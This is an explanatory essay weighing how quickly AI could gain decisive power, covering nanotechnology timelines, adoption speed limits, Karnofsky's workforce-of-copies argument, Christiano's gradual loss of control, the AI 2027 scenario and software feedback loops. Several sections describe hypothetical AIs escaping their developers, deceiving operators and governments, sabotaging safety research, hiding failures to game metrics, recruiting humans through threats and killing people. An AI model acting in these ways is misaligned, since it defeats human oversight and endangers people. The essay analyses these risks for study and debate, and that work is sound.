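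This is good evidence that people underestimate what AI can infer from data. However, as Yudkowsky mentions, AlphaFold 2 learned from an existing database of biological proteins, and the essay objects that nanomachines have no such database. A commenter added that AlphaFold 2 still made errors, and that errors accumulate when everything has to work the first time. A sufficiently accurate designer might still succeed. If a design has 100 new parts, each with an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all of them work is about 0.6%. At 99.9% per part it is about 90%, and spare parts or self-correcting designs would raise it further.

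The essay concludes that people could probably delay nanobots by years if the AI's operators wanted to and the rest of the world cooperated a little. It predicts that this will stay true for at least several years after 2023, but lists developments that could change it over the following decades, including factories that can switch easily between products, capable humanoid robots and further research on nanomachines.

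### Speed limits outside the laboratory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make a broader case for slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They call electricity and the internet "normal" too, so they expect AI to matter a great deal, but over decades. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary whose draft they reviewed, they divide progress into four stages:

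- **Invention** produces new AI methods. Researchers may crowd around popular ideas and neglect better ones, as they neglected neural networks for decades.
- **Innovation** turns methods into products, which often requires experience of real use. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because safety limited how quickly each version could gain experience on the road.
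- **Adoption** depends on how quickly people learn to use the products. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.
- **Diffusion** requires organisations, laws and habits to change. In slides on the same theme, Narayanan compares this to factories' switch to electricity.

The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers need lessons from actual use before they can make the next improvement. In a guide to their essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that an AI able to improve its own design would still face limits outside itself. They also expect advances in science and social science to require experiments on people or organisations, which societies probably won't allow to expand rapidly.

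AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users matter more than the average ones. Hospitals rarely use modern AI in their official tools for predicting sepsis, but in one survey 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies are the most important adopters in the paper's forecast, and they can use their own systems for AI research almost immediately. The paper also argues that learning from experience need not be slow, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Teenagers already have many years' experience of the physical world, but an AI might also bring useful skills from other areas.

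Cotra and Narayanan discussed this last possibility in their debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan agreed that the speed-limit view would be weaker if AIs could transfer skills from games to open-ended tasks or learn in convincing simulations. Strong evidence that AI companies were handing broad decisions to their own systems would also substantially change Narayanan's views. Cotra was more concerned with the first dangerous use of AI than with when it would take over every job. Cautious hospitals and law firms may delay full automation by decades without affecting the first dangerous use, particularly if that use is illegal.

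Limits on how fast new technologies are adopted and spread are a good reason to doubt that world output will suddenly explode, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden attack, because an AI preparing one in secret needs no customers. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that the safety case rests mainly on people's ability to control AI even if it doesn't share human goals. Their later essay, announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), is more about policy than the speed of invention, and sets out the downsides of extraordinary government intervention against new technologies.

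### Impossible, slow or not yet estimated

None of these critics proves that decisive new technologies are impossible, though such a proof would defeat every argument that depends on those technologies. *Making Nanobots* explicitly leaves open whether nanobots are feasible.

To defeat the one-week scenario, critics only need to show that the invention would take years. That would also defeat any other argument in which the AI must have the invention before people can react. In Bostrom's version, the AI prepares in secret and only the final strike is sudden, so critics also need to show that people would notice the work and stop it. Fodor's list of factories, permits and raw materials helps here, because such things are hard to hide. Even then, an AI that could cause a catastrophe with existing technology would not have to wait for the invention. *Contra EY* admits that an AI indifferent to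 its own survival might move faster, for example by tricking a country into nuclear war. It replies that people could already cause some of these disasters themselves, but that is little reason to think an AI couldn't.

Epoch AI makes a weaker claim, that nobody yet knows how long most of these inventions would take. It considers a very rapid rise in AI's abilities quite plausible, and says the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent one. If it is right about the inventions, we can't place much confidence in an estimate of either a week or 30 years. The case for sudden catastrophe would then lack an important piece of evidence, but it would not be refuted, because the inventions might not be very difficult.

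Epoch AI proposes defining one technology precisely, describing the AIs and their equipment, and then estimating the time or resources they would need. The technology could be, for example, nanotechnology or a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.

Epoch AI answers the objection that such work already exists by describing the gaps in it. Forecasts of economic output are little help in predicting when a particular invention will arrive. The fact that fruit flies can double their numbers in days is weak evidence about what AI could build. The closest work is "exploratory engineering", the search for a detailed, plausible route to a future technology. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, for example, took a 1980s design for a self-copying probe and argued that humanity could,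 within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Such studies rarely cover what changes if AIs do the work. The only public exception Epoch AI could think of is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

Epoch AI cites some past successes in reply to people who think the future is too uncertain for this. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take rockets into space, 41 years before one got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits that it chose favourable examples, and says that showing a plausible route is easier than predicting a date. But the third step of its method is to estimate a length of time, and Tsiolkovsky could not have worked out the 41 years from his equation.

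The remaining objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, so Epoch AI would begin with AIs that match top human experts. For nanotechnology, such a study would still need to estimate how many experiments the work would require and how many of them would have to wait for earlier results.

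## The view that existing technology would be enough

Some people who expect AI to endanger humanity accept that inventions take time, but think an AI could take over without new ones, using the money, computers, people and weapons that already exist. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the simplest version of this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes.

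### A workforce of copies

Karnofsky imagines that AIs around the world have begun to cooperate against humanity and, leaving aside whether they would, asks who would win. Each AI in his example can do only roughly what a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. He thinks Bostrom's argument about superintelligence and advanced weapons will convince many readers, but that the number of AIs would be dangerous enough without either.

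His estimate of that number uses the fact that an AI costs far more to train than to run. Drawing on a report by Cotra that forecasts AI's computing needs, he imagines a human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training it takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore pay for this much work:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

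That is enough to run over 300 million copies for a year. If the training had taken only three months, the same machines could run about 1.3 billion copies at once. Karnofsky says his lower figure is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

The result depends heavily on how much computation training takes. If a human-level AI needed only 10^26 operations to train, and the computation needed to run it stayed the same, the equivalent figure would be about 32,000 copies, the size of a large company. Its owner might have much more computing power than one training run used, and so could run more copies. But an uprising by 32,000 workers of ordinary human ability would be much less frightening than one by 300 million.

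Karnofsky expects the copies to multiply. They could work as engineers, scientists or financial traders, spend their earnings on more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one. He suggests that their "virtual economy" could grow at least as large as the human one. That would probably take billions of copies. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, so 317 million AIs would each have to earn about $350,000 to match it, and their pay would presumably fall as they competed for the same work.

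People could still switch off the servers. The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run computers and factories. He suggests several ways to get one:

- They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names.
- They could exploit security holes in the companies running them, so that managers saw AIs hard at work while the machines were doing something else.
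- If they already operated drones and other military equipment, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

From there, the AIs would build up military equipment, break into other people's systems or develop weapons until they were strong enough to win. Karnofsky says that keeping AI scarce might not help, because a single escaped AI would then have plenty of computers to copy itself onto and few rivals competing for them.

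The Cold Takes argument includes research on new weapons, but research by large numbers of human-level AIs at a human pace would not be a technological leap, and Karnofsky gives the AIs other ways to win. He also counts enslaving or confining humanity as defeating it, so the AIs could keep people working. That would make it much easier for the AIs to keep running afterwards.

The assumption that the AIs would cooperate with each other is the more doubtful one. Karnofsky is right that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if all their AIs were on the same side, but if half stayed loyal, humanity would have an enormous workforce too.

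### Losing control by degrees

People could also lose control without an organised revolt. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a decline that begins with AI doing what people ask.

AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure safety, so its AI might learn to keep the count down by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had some effect on the world. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they would be getting richer for a while, and any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

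Some AIs may also seek influence. They would do well in training because being helpful is a good way to gain influence, and choosing the AIs that seem nicest would only reward them for seeming nice. They would behave well until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when a few failures would set off others. It might also come quietly, when military leaders find that their largely automated forces ignore an order.

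This story doesn't depend on any particular invention, but it does require that people have already automated much of government, policing and the armed forces. Otherwise soldiers and officials could carry out the order themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting adoption to take decades therefore apply directly to it. Christiano gives no timetable, but says he would be scared even with several years to prepare. He adds that a fast enough takeoff would look more like the familiar sudden catastrophe, with the same problems arising inside one AI laboratory.

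Christiano later explained to the podcaster Daniel Filan (2021) why people might be unable to reverse such a change. Once they had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AIs, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them from trying.

### Two scenarios without a self-copying machine

Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately left atomically precise manufacturing out of the takeover story in Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the story, an AI called Sable secretly copies itself out of its developer's control, acquires money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic. The survivors come to depend on AI for treatments and on robots for labour, so they supply Sable with more of what it needs.

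The story still depends on an engineered disease, treatments for it and capable robots. Biologists can already alter viruses, and factories make robots. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a disease like Sable's, and robots cannot yet replace a large part of the workforce. The book's nanotechnology supplement gives no timetable for these advances, so the story is better evidence that an AI could take over without nanotechnology than that it could do so quickly.

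AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues, sets out a dated scenario. A fictional American company called OpenBrain fully automates its coding in March 2027. By September it is running 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. They do as much work as 15 million people, about a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure, though each copy is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December.

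Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials and persuades the US government to give it more freedom. During 2028 America and China, fearing each other, set up special zones in which AIs direct the building of robot factories. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, but their AIs have been deceiving them, and the shared AI continues the deception. It kills almost everyone in mid-2030. In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down in late 2027 and people keep control.

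The forecasts behind the scenario have moved later, then earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 by publication. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then placed full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project later shortened its timelines slightly again.

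Another revision, to the time between automated coding and superintelligence, matters more for the speed of takeoff. The scenario allows nine months, but in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland gives a median of two years and roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten. Lifland also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, since keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

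### How much new technology AI 2027 assumes

AI 2027 contains many technologies that did not exist at the end of 2026, although people often present it as a takeover story without magical inventions.

| Technology | When it appears in AI 2027 | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factories producing a million new robots a month | End of 2028 | Robots exist, but nobody makes versatile ones on this scale |
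| A robot economy that could double in about a year without outside help | End of 2028 | Does not exist |
| Attack drones that need no human pilot | 2028 | Early versions exist |
| Swarms of armed, insect-sized drones | 2029 | Tiny flying robots exist in laboratories, but not armed swarms |
| Much better long-range missiles and interceptors | 2029 | Less capable versions exist |
| Chips that can run only an AI with agreed goals | 2029 | Do not exist |
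| Cures for most diseases | 2029 | Do not exist |
| A biological weapon that silently infects almost everyone | Mid-2030 | No publicly known example |
| Brain scans detailed enough for possible revival | Mid-2030 | Do not exist |

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, pointed out that the scenario's graphics show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029 and list nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Kokotajlo agreed that a great many amazing technologies arrive in 2028 and 2029. Human researchers would probably need decades to develop several of them, so "no leap" is a poor description of the scenario as a whole.

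However, the AI gains political power before any of these things exist, through office politics and lobbying. According to a note in the scenario, the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. Later medical advances make the AI more popular but don't give it its power.

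Robots are harder to remove from the scenario. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but people might still switch it off, so it waits for machines that can defeat any resistance and then keep it running without human labour. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress from those that slow automation, such as the time needed to build factories. The scenario reaches superintelligence on the assumption that the first kind would not be much of an obstacle. For the takeover to finish by 2030, AI must also overcome the second kind in about two and a half years.

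Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this speed in the scenario's footnotes. They imagine superintelligences converting existing factories about five times as fast as governments did in the Second World War, partly by instructing each worker over a phone or headset. They also compare the weight of a car factory with the weight of its products. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh 1.5 million tons. The factory weighs perhaps 600,000 tons, an estimate based on its floor area and the weight of the Empire State Building, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months.

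However, a factory that makes its own weight in cars has not made another factory. The comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations that supply the factory, and machine tools are harder to make than car bodies. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect trade with the human economy to fill many of these gaps at first. They suggest that AIs would later develop new ways of mining and refining, and possibly fusion power, so their scenario would involve further inventions.

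The robot numbers in AI 2027 also look too small for its ending. If production starts at a million a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, factories will have made about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. The scenario describes growth speeding up by a factor of about 30 over a few years, which implies a doubling time of seven or eight months. Even at that rate, the total would be about 46 million, less than 1% of the number of working-age people. Robots can work all day and specialise, but the scenario has them filling large parts of the ocean by early 2030, which seems to need much faster growth than that.

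Slower manufacturing would delay this ending but might not prevent it. Lifland told Filan that the team did not feel strongly about the exact wait between superintelligence and takeover. The AI is in no hurry, because it would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, compared with the resources of space. If the robot economy took ten years to build, the AI could wait that long, provided people kept trusting it.

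### Visible and still unopposed

The obvious objection to all these routes is that they are slow and easy to see. Recruits can talk, factories show up on satellite images, and a population of AIs large enough to rival humanity needs a lot of electricity. Karnofsky concedes that if everyone realised what the AIs were doing, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

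A stronger reply in AI 2027 is that people might see everything and approve. The AI doesn't need to hide its factories, because governments want them. It doesn't need to escape from its company either. Lifland argues that an escaped AI would have far less computing power than the AIs at the leading companies, and that people would unite against it if they caught it. An AI that stayed could become indispensable to the company and then to the government.

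People in the scenario learn of the problem in time. An older AI, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves some of its safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. OpenBrain's safety researchers set out their concerns in a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, causing a public outcry. But the evidence is circumstantial, a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The alternative ending starts from the same vote, so the outcome depends more on the committee's decision than on a new invention.

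A real committee might not choose badly, and one decision might not settle the matter. The scenario has one company well ahead of the others, but Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. Several companies with similar AIs could use them to check each other's AIs for dangerous behaviour, although competition might also make each company less careful. Kokotajlo accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario's clean ending. He still thinks people would be in a grim position if the first superintelligence was deceiving its company and government and both trusted it.

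Tom Davidson, who wrote the takeoff report mentioned earlier, was more hopeful in the same discussion. He suggested that employees who didn't want to die could ask the AI for its fifty best ideas for defending humanity, then ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had left out a good idea, they would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo replied that suspicion seldom leads to agreement. He said that many people today don't want an AI company to hold unaccountable power, but when a company neglects reforms that might prevent this, they can't agree on whether the neglect is sinister or just a difference of opinion.

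Davidson also argued that people could offer a misaligned AI a deal for exposing other misaligned AIs, backed by laws they were committed to upholding. An AI planning a coup would have trouble making equally believable promises to its fellow plotters. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, liked the idea of deals but thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

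Whether AI 2027 describes a fast takeoff to AI dominance depends on what counts as dominance. In its scenario, people lose the ability to take power back at the end of 2027, within months of the AI surpassing human researchers and without any new physical technology. The AI becomes able to defeat everyone and survive alone more than two years later, and only because robots and factories have multiplied at a speed no economy has ever reached.

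## Whether AI progress itself needs faster chips, more power or real-world data

AI 2027 assumes that better software is enough to reach superintelligence. If AI also needed new hardware or years of experience in ordinary workplaces, the first step of the takeover argument would depend on other industries.

### The software feedback loop

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes a software feedback loop in which AI designs better software, and the more capable AI that results improves the software further. Software here includes training algorithms, synthetic training data and ways of using extra computing while a model works on an answer. The loop can run on the same chips and the same amount of electricity.

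According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, whether the loop speeds up depends mainly on whether doubling research effort, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then double the quality again. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls the crucial number r. A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs.

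In a simple version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. Therefore:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
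|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 256 years | about 510 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | about 3 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | about 20 months |

80,000 Hours says that studies of past research suggest the value could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it. Even if it is, the loop would eventually run into limits. Davidson's March 2025 model accounts for both the strength of the loop and how soon it fades. Its most likely result is three years of AI progress in one year, but ten is possible.

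If efficiency triples every year, after three years the same chips could run 27 times as many AIs, turning 10 million digital workers into 270 million. The AIs would also be more capable. The original GPT-4 and GPT-5 were released less than three years apart. If three years were enough to get from human level to superintelligence, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition. 80,000 Hours says few people now expect the change to happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time.

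Those experiments also need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, calls this one of the strongest objections to the loop. A thousand times more AI researchers could not run a thousand times more experiments on the same chips. Better software would ease the shortage by reducing the computing needed to train a model to a given standard, but small experiments can be misleading. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a design that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small training runs and by four in runs that are 100,000 times larger. Researchers who had only enough chips for the small runs might discard it.

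### Would the growth last?

Thorstad doubts that any such loop could keep accelerating while intelligence grew by several orders of magnitude. He considers the claim that it could extraordinary and in need of extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often slows down. For example, a well-known 1960 model extended the trend in world population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026.

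One reason growth might slow is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad also cites computer chips, whose capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put vastly more labour and capital into research. The productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18.

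The chip example supports Thorstad's argument less than it seems to. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That gives about five doublings of capacity per doubling of effort (r of about 5), far above the threshold of 1. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an explosion, and Thorstad acknowledges that many opposing models already include them. The better objection is that r could fall as good ideas run out, so a value above 1 today would not guarantee a tenth doubling.

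Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck could hold up the whole process. Better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and energy, and AI could not make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to an intelligence explosion that needs new hardware, but a much weaker one to an explosion that runs on existing chips. In that case, the relevant worry is that algorithms may already be nearly as good as they can get.

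His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other measures. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The strength of this objection depends on how intelligence is measured. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores, so a linear rise in rating gives a player an exponentially growing advantage. But Thorstad is right that 27 times the efficiency need not mean 27 times the intelligence, since much of the gain might be extra copies.

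The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately more intelligent machine. He compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, is weak evidence about later growth.

### How much recent progress came from algorithms

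Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing a newer method needs to reach the same ability, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would increase 216-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold if it improved threefold a year.

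Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success.

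Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A figure for one training run doesn't contradict this, because it excludes the experiments that made the run so efficient. Reinforcement learning also uses chips.

Past efficiency gains may also overstate what is possible with a fixed stock of chips, because companies were buying more chips throughout and some methods work better at larger scales. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company's new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient as the previous year's when it tests them on a larger training run, but only 2.5 times at the old size. Measured as a growth rate, the second gain is about a quarter smaller, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, before their training runs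 have grown much.

Falling below the threshold would also not end rapid progress right away. With an r of 0.9 and a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold gain would take about seven years instead of three, which is slow compared with other scenarios in this debate but still extremely fast by ordinary standards.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had unusual access to the company's internal data. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change,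 and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

This weakens an argument Naam made shortly before. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of Naam's supporting points was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's findings, which include unreleased models, suggest that progress has accelerated, but they don't show that the loop can sustain itself. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists in the same debate, argue that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last.

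METR also did not observe a loop running on a fixed stock of chips. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports sceptics' objection that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Steady growth in computing might have been necessary for the acceleration even if some other change caused it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing or data, but it had little confidence in that assessment. Anthropic also cut from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

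Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tests more directly whether AI could do the inventive part alone. Two models tried to match the gain from a recent training method that people had developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent one.

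These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people rather than doing research by itself. An assistant can double a laboratory's pace, but as long as people must supply the ideas it lacks, their speed limits how fast AI can improve AI. That limit may not last. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research is much like mathematics, where AI went from useless to extraordinary in a few years. But a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing a new training method requires a training run.

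### Skills that need practice

Even if AI took over all AI research, it might become superhuman only at things it could practise inside a data centre. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AIs become good at what they practise, and that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of work. Coding is an exception, because programmers have put their work on the internet. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice rather than the work itself, so learning to win elections from political biographies would be like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

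An AI that learned more from each example would need fewer examples, but Reed argues that many tasks have none. He doesn't think simulation would fill the gap either, because an AI can't grade its own attempts at a task it doesn't yet understand. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. In business and politics, much of the relevant information doesn't exist until real people react to something. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated AI might therefore keep improving its test scores without getting much better at real-world tasks.

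Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that a learning method can transfer very well to new tasks even if a trained model transfers badly. The method behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess is poor at Go. Human brains evolved for hunting but can do string theory. A data centre might therefore produce an excellent general learner that could then pick up other skills outside. The data centre would have some real tasks on which to test the learner, but Reed doubts that a few would be enough.

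People are proof that it's possible to learn from much less data than AI does. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (pieces of words) by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Davidson expects AI to close this gap quickly, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Dwarkesh isn't sure that AI has made much progress on closing it in recent years, and thinks more and better data explains most of the improvement in models.

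Given Forethought's reply, an AI is unlikely to remain incompetent outside the data centre forever, but its first lessons would still take time. Reed compares the newly escaped AI to himself playing *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game in which weeks of preparation prove useless within minutes. A very fast learner might win its second or third game, and many copies could play at once and share what they learned. But each game would still last twelve hours, and in the real world others might notice what the AI was trying to do.

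The shortage of practice would also affect some routes to power more than others. Reed makes an exception for coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer. These are close to the skills Agent-5 uses to gain influence in AI 2027. Reed is much more doubtful that an AI could design a superior drone without seeing its first prototypes crash.

### Progress on existing chips

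If every chip factory closed on the day AI became able to do all AI research, the world's existing machines could still produce three years of progress in the next year, on Davidson's central estimate. The result might be hundreds of millions of digital workers, superhuman at programming, mathematics and AI research, and perhaps at breaking into computers, which they could practise inside the data centre. They would have no more robots than before. Whether they counted as superintelligent would depend largely on how quickly they could learn the skills Reed describes.

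If the software loop is too weak, AI could still improve as the number of chips grows. 80,000 Hours says chip production has been doubling roughly every year, and that more capable AI would earn money to buy more chips. People who expect this route to matter most predict an acceleration over five to 20 years, compared with three to 12 months for an explosion in software. Growth through more chips would need many more factories and power stations, but no sudden leap in technology.

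An AI could try to shorten those years by inventing a far better chip, but even a factory that already has the right machines takes months to make a batch. A rise to superintelligence within days or weeks would therefore have to come from software.

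## How far thinking can replace experiments

An AI that became superintelligent through software alone would have the same laboratories as the week before. How soon it could invent a new physical technology would depend on how many experiments it still needed and how long they took.

Suppose a research project would take people ten years, with 80% of that time spent thinking. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the bottleneck formula gives a speedup of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, and two years of experiments remain. If the experimental work also goes five times faster, the project takes 2 / 5 = 0.4 years, or just under five months. That second speedup could come from running half as many rounds of experiments, each taking 40% as long.

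The table shows how long the same project would take with instant thinking and different assumptions about the rest.

| Share of the ten years spent thinking | Experiments at the old pace | Experiments 5 times faster | Experiments 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 1 year | 10 weeks |
| 80% | 2 years | 5 months | 4 weeks |
| 95% | 6 months | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| 99% | 5 weeks | 1 week | 1.5 days |

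Some experiments may not speed up at all. If six months of the two years were spent waiting for cells to grow, and only the work in the other eighteen months went five times faster, the project would take nearly ten months instead of about five.

### Six ways to save time on tests

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could shrink the experimental part a great deal. Their supplement *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* lists six ways to do it:

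1. Find the answer in observations people have already made, or in a simulation. AIs can already learn to control some robots this way.
2. Think of a quicker test that is just as reliable.
3. Run many quick but unreliable tests at once and combine the results.
4. Test several things in one complicated experiment and disentangle the results afterwards.
5. Build equipment that does experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes many different drugs from a single order.
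6. Take the ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is right.

All six are real techniques, and some can save a lot of time. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain germ. A chemist could number the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit. Each mixture contains every compound that has a 1 in that position. The mixtures that kill the germ show which digits of the right compound's number are 1s, so ten tests in a single round replace a thousand. The method fails if two compounds work or if one blocks another, though a better-designed set of mixtures could handle some of these cases.

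Combining unreliable tests works well if they go wrong for different reasons. If a quick test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. But repeating a test on mice doesn't reveal how people differ from mice. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter clinical trials succeed, according to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, even though they have usually passed tests on cells and animals.

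Preparing for every possibility gets harder as the doubts multiply. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the GPS satellites, whose designers planned for Einstein's theory to be right or wrong. In 1977 engineers launched a test satellite with a relativity correction that they could switch on from the ground. They ran its clock without the correction for about 20 days, saw that Einstein was right and switched it on. One switch was enough because there was one main doubt. Ten independent yes-or-no doubts give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. A designer can sometimes deal with each doubt separately, but not if the answer to one changes what the others require.

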